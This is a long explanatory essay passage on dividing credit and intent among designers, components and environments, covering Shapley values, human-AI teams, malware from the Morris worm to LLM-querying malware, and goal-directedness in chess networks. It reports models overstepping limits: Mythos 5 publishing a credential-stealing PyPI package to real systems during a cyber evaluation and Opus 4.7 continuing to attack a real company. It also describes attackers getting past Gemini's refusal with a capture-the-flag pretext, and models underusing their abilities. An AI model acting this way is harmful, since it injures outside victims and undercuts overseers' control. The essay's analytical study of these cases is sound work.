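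Selection can also work in two stages. A gardener can pick a sieve, which then picks out the stones. In another of Ashby's examples, a man hesitates between the only two plumbers he knows and decides on Green, which is a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes 15.6 bits because the list is so much longer.

Ashby's textbook of the same year, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, applies this to a thermostat in a water bath. The water needs correcting 100 times a day for a year, and each correction is a one-bit choice between raising and lowering the temperature, for a total of 36,500 bits. If designing the thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, its maker gets about 36 times as much correct selection as he put in.

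The additional selection comes mostly from the bath. Whenever the thermostat responds to the water's temperature, it uses information that its designer never had. Ashby also mentions random sources and the people who designed and made the components. His own machine, the homeostat, had four connected boxes and had to keep four needles steady in the middle. He supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, and the machine rejected one after another until the needles settled. Ashby had chosen the test for the combinations, but he didn't know which one would pass.

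The critic is right that selection has to come from somewhere, but it doesn't all have to come from the designer. Samuel's draughts program got its weights from games in much the same way, and even the locksmith got his 13.9 bits by measuring the lock. Ashby thought genes do something similar when they build a brain that learns from its surroundings, since an adult can cope with more than the genes could have specified in detail.

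He also suggested that intellectual power might be just the power of appropriate selection. The thermostat is an awkward case for this view because its 36,500 bits come from repeatedly making the same simple choice. Someone who knows the rule "heat if cold, cool if hot" will probably give most of the credit to whoever thought of the rule.

Ashby himself warned against asking how much design a machine contains. One of his exercises concerns a penny stamp made of 15,000 dots, each with ten possible intensities. Choosing every dot takes nearly 50,000 bits, but the Queen picked the stamp from three finished designs, which took only 1.6 bits. The measure applies to the act of choosing a design rather than the design itself. Strictly, the 13.9 bits describe what the locksmith did, and saying they are "embodied in the key" is shorthand for that.

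### When the order matters

Bits are convenient for dividing credit because they add up over successive selections. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits. If one person narrows the choice by 2 bits and another by 3, somebody still has to supply the remaining 0.7.

Credit is easy to divide when the parts of a problem are independent. If the locksmith makes the first three cuts in the key and an apprentice makes the other three, each has contributed about 7 bits, whoever went first. Independence also makes searching faster. Trying whole keys may take 15,625 attempts, but testing each cut separately would take at most 30. Ashby's example has a thousand components with a hundred settings each. At one test a second, trying every combination would take far longer than the age of the universe, while testing the components separately would take just over a day.

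But many contributions overlap. In an example adapted from Ashby, with invented numbers, a couple choose from 64 cars. The husband wants one under £1,000, and 16 qualify. The wife wants five seats, and 8 qualify, of which 4 are also under £1,000. If the husband goes first, he contributes 2 bits by cutting the list from 64 to 16, and the wife contributes 2 more by cutting it from 16 to 4. If the wife goes first, she contributes 3 bits and he contributes 1. Their preferences and the final four cars are the same in both cases.

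### Parts that need one another

Credit is harder to divide when a part is useless without the others. In another invented example, an AI system has to repair a company's website. It may have stored knowledge of common faults, a run-time search that works out and compares possible repairs, and access to the site to see what is wrong and fix it. Without access, it can only email the company one suggestion. Suppose its chances of success are as follows.

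| Parts present | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Stored knowledge | 0.10 |
| Search | 0.05 |
| Access | 0 |
| Knowledge and search | 0.20 |
| Knowledge and access | 0.50 |
| Search and access | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.80 |

One way to measure a part's contribution is to remove it from the complete system. Without knowledge, the chance of success falls from 0.80 to 0.15, a loss of 0.65. Without search it falls to 0.50, a loss of 0.30, and without access it falls to 0.20, a loss of 0.60. These losses sum to 1.55, nearly twice the original 0.80, because a success that needs all three parts is counted three times, once for each part.

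Adding each part alone to an empty system has the opposite problem, since the gains of 0.10, 0.05 and 0 sum to only 0.15. In *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe the extreme case of a group that produces 1 together and nothing if any member leaves. The group would lose the whole 1 if any member left, but it can't credit each member with that much.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each part contributes. The husband who contributes 2 bits in one order and 1 in the other gets 1.5, and the wife gets 2.5. The website example has six orders.

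| Order of joining | Knowledge adds | Search adds | Access adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, search, access | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Knowledge, access, search | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Search, knowledge, access | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Search, access, knowledge | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Access, knowledge, search | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Access, search, knowledge | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.358 | 0.158 | 0.283 |

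Before rounding, the averages sum to exactly 0.80. With many parts it is quicker to go through the combinations than the orders:

φ(i) = Σ [(c − 1)! × (n − c)! ÷ n!] × [v(C) − v(C without i)], summed over every combination C that includes part i.

- φ(i) (phi) is the Shapley value of part i.
- n is the number of parts in the whole system, and c is the number in C.
- v(C) is the chance of success with the parts in C.
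- The exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! = 6, and 0! counts as 1. The fraction is the share of orders in which part i joins just after the rest of C.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Shapley value* lists the conditions that make this division fair. The shares of the parts that matter must sum to the total, so a part that never makes a difference gets nothing. Interchangeable parts get equal shares. If we add the results of two tasks together, each part's share of the combined result is the sum of its shares in the two tasks. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets all these conditions.

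### Choosing a figure

A company worried about what the system might do should look at how much the chance of success falls when each part is removed. Cutting off access lowers it almost as much as deleting the knowledge, and is probably much easier.

A company deciding what to add to a knowledgeable model it already has should compare the gains from that starting point, which are 0.40 for access and 0.10 for search. After it adds access, adding search gains another 0.30, so search may be worth buying then even if it wasn't before.

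The Shapley value is a suitable way for three suppliers to divide an £800 fee, giving them about £358, £158 and £283. It doesn't predict what will happen if one of them leaves. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects, and it averages over combinations that may never be built.

None of these figures shows where the system's intelligence is. Suppose we add the electricity supply as a fourth part, though nobody would look for intelligence there. Nothing works without it, so removing it loses the full 0.80, more than removing any other part. Its Shapley value is also the largest, at about 0.283, while knowledge falls to 0.225, access to 0.192 and search to 0.100.

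Even if we left out electricity, which Barack and Jaegle's specificity condition would exclude because every task needs it, access would still have a larger share than search, although access chooses nothing. The shares also depend on how finely we divide the system. If we list access as a user name and a password, each useless without the other, their combined share rises from 0.283 to 0.383 and the share for knowledge falls to 0.283, although the system hasn't changed.

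The figures also leave out how the system was created. They would be the same whether the stored knowledge was a lookup table that engineers had filled in by hand or something the system had learned by itself. They measure how much success depends on a part, and success can depend on a part that does no selecting.

### Parts that get in each other's way

In the website example no addition does harm, but in real systems one can. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports exact Shapley values for five components that developers add to a language model to make an agent, based on all 32 combinations. On a test of questions that require several facts, tool use had a value of +0.177 and a reasoning component +0.028. Planning had a value of −0.029, so on average the agent did worse with it.

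On a test of school mathematics, the agent answered 43% of 100 questions correctly with tools, reasoning and reflection, but only 24% with all five components, hardly better than the 22% it got with tools alone. The components' values also changed with the task. Reflection had a value of 0.004 on the first test and 0.065 on the second, so even a carefully calculated share describes a component's contribution to one task, not a fixed amount of ability. The agent used a fairly small model, and planning may be more useful to a larger one.

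Some evidence suggests that such values reflect differences in quality. In *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025), the values for planning, reasoning and action on algebra problems had correlations of 0.81, 0.77 and 0.67 with separate scores for the quality of that work. But another language model gave those scores, so they are less independent than human scores would be.

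### People working with AI

The same question arises when one of the parts is a person. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The analysis used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

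On average, the human-AI combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). People measure uplift by comparing the combination with humans alone, so the uplift can look very good even when the AI would do better without the person.

Two of the experiments illustrate this with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help. In the other, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, the combination did better than the human alone when the human was the better partner (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

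The hotel reviews also show how much measures of credit can differ. If guessing gets half the reviews right, the human improves on guessing by 5 percentage points but lowers the AI's accuracy by 4. The human's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, half a percentage point. So the human's fair share of the credit is positive, although the AI would do better alone.

In over 95% of the systems in these experiments, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the human and the AI in advance. The analysis also left out tasks that either the human or the AI can't do alone, where working together might help most.

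The results also varied more than the average suggests. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect in either direction. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed all 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. There was tentative evidence that results were better when people found out whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better teamwork when people got this feedback and with worse teamwork when they didn't.

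The overall pattern persists with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results, all on generative AI, from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The combinations again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53). They did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35), by a slightly larger margin than before, though only 171 of the results allowed that comparison. Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

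AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction for this analysis, and its authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some results may contain errors. It also included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of them probably tested weaker models than those in use by late 2026. If AI's lead over humans on those tasks has grown since then, the earlier results suggest that a human who makes the final decision may now be lowering the team's performance more than before.

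## Malware and other tools built to pursue their maker's goals

When a person and an AI classify birds together, both are present during the work. Malware is software that does things its victims don't want, and its author, like the maker of a mousetrap, may be absent when it runs. It would be convenient if an expert could tell from the program alone whether it was harmful.

In *A framework for modelling trojans and computer virus infection*, Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns argue that this question "makes no sense" for a virus. A Trojan is a program that passes for something else and does something unwanted, and a virus is a Trojan that also turns other programs into carriers. One of their examples is a program that has the name "dir", usually given to a command that lists files, but does something different. If its name described what it did, the same code might be a useful tool.

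They therefore define a Trojan as a relation between two states of a whole computer that look alike to the user at first but later behave differently. The relation is symmetrical, so unless we know which program people expected to find, we could equally call the real login program an impostor of a hacker's fake one.

A virus also needs other programs to infect. The Turing machine, the idealized computer that theorists normally use, has no "other" programs, so Thimbleby and colleagues add an environment, a list that links names to programs. A pocket calculator whose list never changes can't catch a virus, whatever code somebody writes. Sometimes the environment includes the victim. One Trojan displays a warning about a hardware fault, with an instruction to switch off the computer. It does no direct damage, but a user who obeys may lose unsaved work.

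Thimbleby and colleagues use the same point against Fred Cohen's well-known proof that no detector can recognize every virus by examining its code. Cohen imagined a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the answer is "not a virus", so either answer is wrong. They object that his program only mentions a routine called "infect-executable", and whether that routine infects anything depends on what the name refers to on a particular computer.

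Whether a program is a virus usually has an answer for an ordinary office computer, but may have none if the type of computer isn't specified. Capabilities likewise make sense under stated conditions. Antivirus software can search for known pieces of code because millions of computers are so similar that nobody bothers to state the conditions.

### The Morris worm

A worm spreads from machine to machine like a virus but runs without attaching to another program. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released one onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. The appeal judges in his criminal case wrote that he wanted to show how poor network security was (*United States v. Morris*, 2d Cir. 1991). He meant the worm to spread widely while using little computing time, so that nobody would notice it.

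Morris knew about flaws in two widely used programs and knew that people choose weak passwords. He put this knowledge into the worm's code, along with several ways of getting into a machine. After its release, the worm ran without an operator. Spafford explains in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) that it read files on each infected machine to find others it could reach, then tried to get into them.

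The environment supplied the flaws, the weak passwords and the lists of which machines trusted one another. Some sites found that the worm had quickly broken more than half of their passwords. But it could infect only two kinds of computer, both running versions of the same operating system, and its code was harmless on any other machine.

Morris also tried to limit the number of copies. Before copying itself onto a machine, the worm checked whether a copy was already there, and if so it normally didn't add another. He worried that other programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. Switching a computer off would kill the worm, and people typically did this every week or two.

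He thought this was safe because he expected few attempts. To use invented numbers, if a machine that already had a copy received seven more attempts a week, it would gain one extra copy, which would disappear when somebody next switched the machine off. If it received 700 attempts a day, it would gain a hundred copies a day. Each copy searched for more machines to infect, so more copies meant more attempts. Morris had badly underestimated the number of attempts, and computers around the country slowed down or crashed. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

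When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

If the internet had consisted of different machines, Morris would presumably have written different code. The worm could adapt only in small ways, such as trying another route when one failed. Nothing in it responded to the damage it was doing, whereas Morris changed course as soon as he found out. By the causal test, he was the one who cared about the worm going unnoticed.

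The Second Circuit upheld his conviction. It ruled that prosecutors had to prove he intended to access the computers without permission, but not that he intended to stop other people from using them. The law could therefore hold him responsible for a result he had tried to avoid.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, had a much narrower target. It sabotaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility.

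Before releasing the Stuxnet worm, its makers knew which industrial controllers the target plant used, how the equipment was arranged and how fast the motors normally ran. The worm contained a description of this equipment and compared it with the equipment it found. If the two matched, it occasionally changed the speed of the motors while showing the operators normal readings. The plant's control system had no direct internet connection, so the makers couldn't rely on sending instructions and had to decide nearly everything in advance. They also set a date in 2012 after which the worm would stop spreading.

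Stuxnet reached roughly 100,000 computers and on almost all of them did little except copy itself. It needed only a comparison at run time to pick out one plant, because people had already done the difficult part, which was finding out what the plant looked like. Ashby describes a similar division of work, in which a man decides on a plumber and leaves his secretary to find the number in the directory.

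If Natanz had used different motors, Stuxnet's makers would have written a different description of their target. Without that change, Stuxnet would have reached the plant and done nothing, because it could not revise the description itself. Crediting the makers therefore explains far more about Stuxnet than crediting Morris explains about his worm, which could work on thousands of machines he knew nothing about. But Stuxnet's makers did not fully control it. It spread so far beyond its target that researchers all over the world studied it, which the makers surely didn't want.

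### Malware that consults a language model

Stuxnet's makers had to work out its actions before releasing it. Some recent malware instead uses a language model to work out some of its actions while running. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes four families of such malware and distinguishes those attackers had used from those still in development.

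| Malware | What the language model does | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents and system information | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Helps to search an infected machine for secrets | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes code that finds, steals and encrypts files | Experimental |

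PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google had seen querying a language model in a live operation. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. The malware's developers decided what to steal and stored plain-English requests for suitable commands in the program. When it ran, it sent these requests to an open model hosted by the company Hugging Face, probably using stolen credentials, and carried out the commands that came back without checking them. It depended on its surroundings for the model and for a victim who believed the program was for generating images.

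The model wrote the commands, but it had very little to decide. The requests that Google published contain nothing about the victim, so the model couldn't tailor its answer. If the victims had kept their documents in other folders, the malware would have missed those documents until a developer changed the request. The developers could have written the commands themselves and stored them in the malware in place of the requests. Using a model may have helped to hide the commands, since a scanner can't find commands that aren't in the file.

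QUIETVAULT uses AI tools that are already installed on the victim's computer, so its developers don't have to supply a model. On a machine without such tools, it can still steal certain login credentials by conventional means.

The two experimental families are evidence of what developers were trying to build rather than what attackers could do. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. In one version, its developer had switched off the function meant to update the code.

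PROMPTSPY, a later program for Android phones, gives the model more to do. According to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it sends Google's Gemini model a description of the screen and a goal. The model chooses an action and its position, such as a tap on a certain button, and the malware performs it. If a phone maker moves the button, the model can choose a different position without help from the malware's developers.

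Unlike PROMPTSTEAL, which used fixed requests, this malware can adapt to its surroundings after release. But a separate part of the program supplies the goal, and Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the developers designed it this way so that they could use the same malware for several purposes. The model works out where to tap to get what the developers want from the phone. Without the model, the malware could not navigate an unfamiliar screen, although it would still have its other functions.

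Judging one part by itself is as difficult here as with the "dir" program. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the malware HONESTCUE as probably a proof of concept. HONESTCUE sends Gemini a request for code and uses the answer to download and run further malware. Its stored request is "not malicious in its own right", and the company that runs the model may see only that request, in which case it would be unlikely to object.

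Attackers can also lie to a model about why they are asking. One group with links to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into, and the model declined. The group then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag exercise, a security competition in which players break into practice machines to find hidden text, and Gemini gave it useful information. Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that the same questions from a real competitor would have been harmless.

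### A package written by an AI model

Anthropic's models broke into real organizations while taking part in capture-the-flag exercises. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports what Anthropic found after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

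In one run, the model Mythos 5 had to break into a made-up company. It found instructions for the company's new developers to install a software package that didn't exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, a real public registry, expecting the company's systems to install it.

The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent login credentials from that system back to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems. The model had no information about the company before then.

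Mythos 5 could write the package and had information about what the fictional company would install. It had also considered whether the internet was real, and reasoned that if it was, publishing the package would be "NOT okay". But it decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognize the authorities that certified its connections and because the date was 2026. When the scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

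The package contained code to run on any machine that installed it and send information back. The environment provided an open connection, a public registry and computers that install unfamiliar software automatically. The package could not change its target, but its maker was still running and could. The tools in the earlier cases mostly carried out decisions that people had already made, whereas this package's maker was itself an artifact and made new decisions when the package produced an unexpected result.

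If the instructions had named a different package, the model would almost certainly have used that name. It is less clear whether it would have stopped if it had known the targets were real. Its own reasoning suggests so, and in a separate incident an unreleased Anthropic model did stop once it realized its targets were real. But in all four of its runs, Opus 4.7, an older model, recognized that it was attacking a real company and carried on.

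Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to a failure of its test arrangements than of the models' values. This seems reasonable for the original aim of finding the flag, which came from the test, but it explains less about how Mythos 5 pursued that aim. The model needed an account to publish the package, and an email address to open the account. It even tried to get money for a phone number before it found an email provider that didn't require a phone number. Anthropic says this fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed. Anthropic is also judging its own product, and was still arranging an outside review when it published its explanation.

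Neither Anthropic nor Irregular meant the package to reach those 15 systems, and Mythos 5 apparently didn't believe they were real. We can trace the package back through the model to the people who trained and tested it, but we find no intention to harm the victims anywhere along the way. To explain why those particular machines ran it, we have to look at the package and how the machines were set up.

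### A virus with no designer

Nobody designed natural viruses, yet they can fit their hosts as closely as Stuxnet fitted its plant. Viruses copy themselves imperfectly, and the variants that spread best in the available hosts become more common. A virus that had passed through other hosts would have different genes, so the fit comes from the virus's history and not from anyone's knowledge or wishes.

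A single virus particle, like Stuxnet, can't redesign itself, but its descendants can change because selection continues as long as the virus spreads. In 1950, scientists in Australia released the myxoma virus to control the country's rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, strains milder than the one the scientists had chosen were common, because rabbits that survived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus and spread it.

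The Morris worm's copies were all the same, so nothing similar happened to it. If they had varied in how often they duplicated themselves, those that did so less often might have gone unnoticed for longer and become more common. Morris could then have got something closer to the worm he wanted without doing anything more.

Thimbleby and colleagues think the comparison with biology is seriously misleading. Robert Koch's rules for finding the cause of a disease require a scientist to isolate a germ from a sick host, grow it separately and show that it makes a healthy host sick. Some computer viruses change form each time they infect a program, and Thimbleby and colleagues argue that no general procedure could isolate what these forms have in common. They add that such viruses usually vary by methods like encryption, which ensure that every copy works, whereas biological mutations may produce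 copies that don't.

These are good reasons to check medical methods before borrowing them. They matter less for assigning credit, where the useful difference is whether the creation process ends on release. It ended for the Morris worm but continues for a biological virus in the wild. PROMPTFLUX might eventually blur this distinction. One version was meant to have Gemini rewrite its whole code every hour and to keep the instructions for doing so in each new version. If many such copies spread, the defenders' antivirus software would select among them by removing the ones it recognized and leaving the others to multiply. Google found no sign that this had happened.

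### Stopping the tool and finding its maker

Defenders usually have to deal with the artifact before they know anything about its maker. Less than 12 hours after people first noticed the Morris worm, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had published steps to slow it down. These included a preliminary repair to the mail program and a suggestion to rename some standard tools the worm needed on each victim's machine. By the next evening, the group had released repairs for all the flaws. Spafford writes that the remaining work was to analyse the code and discover who had released the worm, and why.

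The worm depended on certain flaws and tools in its surroundings, so removing them protected a machine without changing the worm itself. Malware that queries a model also depends on the company running the model, which can cut off access. Google, for example, disabled the accounts and other resources associated with PROMPTSPY. Cutting off access wouldn't work against malware that runs its own model on the infected machine.

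Makers who still control their malware can also respond to the defence. The operators of PROMPTSPY can replace its access keys and server addresses while it is running, so blocking one server may not stop it for long. A defender then has to treat the operators as part of the system. If nobody controls a worm any more, its author's regret, imprisonment or death doesn't protect the computers it can still infect.

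An investigator tries to work back from the code to the person who made it. Stuxnet's code described the plant in detail, which implied that its makers had good intelligence and greatly narrowed the list of suspects. The evidence in *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) is mostly about what the Morris worm didn't do. The worm sent no information from infected machines and didn't write to their files, except to copy itself. Spafford concluded "with some certainty" that it was benign in intent, provided that only one version existed. A second version aimed at selected machines could have gone unnoticed, because nobody had organized a comparison of copies from different sites.

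That inference matches what Morris later said he intended, but inferring intent this way is generally risky. Someone planning a destructive attack might release a harmless-looking worm first to see how far it spread. The code also didn't identify Morris. According to the FBI, one of his friends called the *New York Times* anonymously to say the worm was a harmless experiment that had gone wrong, and in later conversations accidentally used Morris's initials, RTM.

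An AI may now be one of the makers an investigator is looking for. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had a program for getting past the second step of a login. It had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find the flaw the program exploits and to write the program. Its evidence included tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score in the code. These clues may show whether an AI helped to write the code, but not who asked for it or why.

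PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package that Mythos 5 had published, without anyone having to trace its author. The removal protected people who might have installed the package later, but did nothing to stop the model from writing another. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found runs in which a model might have reached the internet.

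## Whether an AI is safe because it is only a tool

Stuxnet didn't search for a plan and had no goals of its own, but it was still a danger to uranium plants. Yet people often argue that an AI system is safe because one of its components does no search and has no goal.

People also often make the opposite argument, that a highly capable component must have goals of its own, which may differ from ours. Both arguments leave out a step, the first in going from a part to the whole system and the second in going from skill to motive.

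### Two perfect players of noughts and crosses

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, compares two programs that play noughts and crosses in the essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. One takes the rules and the position as input and uses minimax, which searches the possible continuations and picks the move with the best result against the opponent's best replies. The other looks up the position in a table and plays the move listed there. The table needs at most 3⁹ = 19,683 entries, because each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross. Both programs play perfectly and make the same moves.

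Shah then reverses the rules so that whoever gets three in a row loses. Suppose crosses has the top-left and top-middle squares, the top-right square is empty and it is crosses' turn. The table still lists top right, which used to win but now loses immediately. The minimax program calculates that this move loses and plays somewhere else.

The minimax program copes with the rule change only because it reads the rules each time. If its programmer had written the old rules into the code, it would search just as thoroughly but make the same losing move as the table. So search helps only if the part of the system that searches receives the new rules.

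The difference matters for safety because, as Shah puts it, we attribute goals to predict what a system will do in new circumstances. People worry most about what it will do when someone tries to switch it off. If a program searches for ways to fetch coffee, and its model of the world is good enough to predict that it can't fetch coffee once it is off, plans that prevent the shutdown will score higher than plans that don't. A table contains no response to the off switch unless whoever filled it put one there. The absence of search therefore removes the danger of plans that nobody foresaw, but harmful answers that somebody stored on purpose, as in Stuxnet, are just as dangerous.

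*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Behavior isn't part of the definition, so the minimax player is an optimizer and the table is not, even though an opponent couldn't tell them apart until the rules changed. Hubinger and colleagues wanted the definition because they worried that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, with an objective different from the one its developers trained it on.

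Shah considers search neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness. A program could search through all its possible actions for one whose name begins with the letter A, which hardly counts as a goal. Many people pursue goals without having any goal written into their brains that they use to score actions. A reader replied that the letter-A program is easy to exclude by ruling out objectives that depend on the names of actions. That seems right, but it doesn't address people, who are goal-directed even though nobody can point to the objective.

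### Chess networks between table and search

Large neural networks are hard to classify as either a table or a search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This produced about 15 billion estimates, which would have taken Stockfish 8,864 days on a single machine. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the network rates each legal move once and plays the highest-rated one, without explicitly working through any replies.

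The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training, so it can't have been looking positions up, as a program with an endgame tablebase does. Stockfish had done the searching beforehand, and the network had learned to approximate the results, even for new positions.

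The network's lack of a plan showed when it was winning easily. If it rated several moves close to 100%, it might start on one route to checkmate and then switch to another, because it had no record of its earlier moves. It sometimes drew or even lost such games. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for play on Lichess. If the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice. The network used no explicit search itself, but it earned its Lichess rating with a little help from Stockfish, which does search.

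Search still improved play. In the same paper's tournament, the network from another program, Leela Chess Zero, was rated 2292 when it chose moves by itself and 2858 when it guided a search. A gap of that size means the version with search would score about 96% of the points against the version without it.

A network that does no explicit search might still do something similar internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's network, which they ran without its usual search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network is given only the first position and has to choose the knight move. The researchers tested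 whether it already represents the rook move at that point.

To find out, Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's internal activity for one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. When they did this for the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example), the average effect on the correct first move was equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to 13%. Replacing the activity for most other squares had far less effect. A simple program that read the network's activity could also identify the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time. But the researchers had selected puzzles that seemed to need look-ahead, and they don't claim that the network uses it in every position.

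Both papers are from 2024, and later research has strengthened the evidence for look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. Considering several lines brings it closer to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by search, though an optimizer in their sense also needs an explicit objective. But the look-ahead varied a great deal from one position to another, which makes it less useful for predicting behaviour.

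In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of chess puzzles in which the network's middle layers favour the winning move but its final output is a different move. In their main set of 8,648 puzzles, 87% involved sacrificing a piece, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The look-ahead was working normally. A separate output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the correct move higher 97% of the time. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal activity to weaken its bias towards cautious play, it played the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

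Someone who found the look-ahead and assumed it determined the moves would have made wrong predictions on those puzzles. So finding search inside a component is weaker evidence about its behaviour than the comparison of a table with minimax suggests.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a chess version of Shah's rule change in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a network the same size as the one built by Ruoss and colleagues, but only to copy Stockfish's best move. It was much weaker than the earlier network, with a Lichess rating of 1550. Its rating was 1571 in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Against weakened versions of Stockfish, however, it fell from third place out of six in ordinary chess to fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that its Lichess rating held up because human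 players also rely on familiar openings and so play worse in Chess960 too, whereas Stockfish searches in the same way wherever the pieces start.

They also tried Horde, a game with a different aim. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network's rating fell to 1178, better than only 8.4% of players on the site, and it came last in the tournament. But it won 76 of its 250 games as Black, even though that aim had never featured in its training. It had learned that capturing pieces is usually good, which also helps Black in Horde.

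Ordinary Stockfish couldn't play Horde, because it searches for checkmate and White has no king to checkmate. Mészáros and colleagues had to replace it with Fairy-Stockfish, a version adapted for other kinds of chess. The change of aim made the engine that searches unusable, while the network that only imitates it kept playing, but badly. Knowing whether a system searches therefore isn't enough to tell us which changes it can handle. We have to try them or know a good deal about its training.

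### From skill to motive

These networks are also evidence against the mirror inference. "It wants to win" is a good guide to most of the moves Ruoss and colleagues' network makes, but a player that wanted to win wouldn't keep switching between two ways to checkmate until the game was drawn.

Shah suspects that people often attribute goals to a system because they don't know how it works. His example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned a team video game by playing against itself. Someone who knows how it was trained can guess that it never met an opponent who stands still to become invisible, and that it would probably handle one badly. Knowing only that it "wants to win" wouldn't help anyone predict that weakness. We might attribute a goal to a program because we have no better way of predicting it, or because the goal predicts its behaviour accurately even in new situations. Only the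 second reason would justify expecting the program to gather resources or resist being switched off.

Language models can also have abilities that they don't fully use towards a goal they are given, as Everitt and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They first tested a model on the separate parts of a task, such as gathering information or carrying out a plan, and used the results to estimate how well it should do on the whole task. To use invented numbers, if the estimated success rate is 80% and the model succeeds 60% of the time, something other than lack of ability accounts for the gap.

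Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did less well than their abilities allowed, and prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. Those models are well over a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how hard current ones try. They do show that measuring how often a model succeeds is different from measuring how fully it uses its abilities. Because the prompt supplied the goal, the experiments don't show whether a model has any goals of its own.

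### The argument from map software

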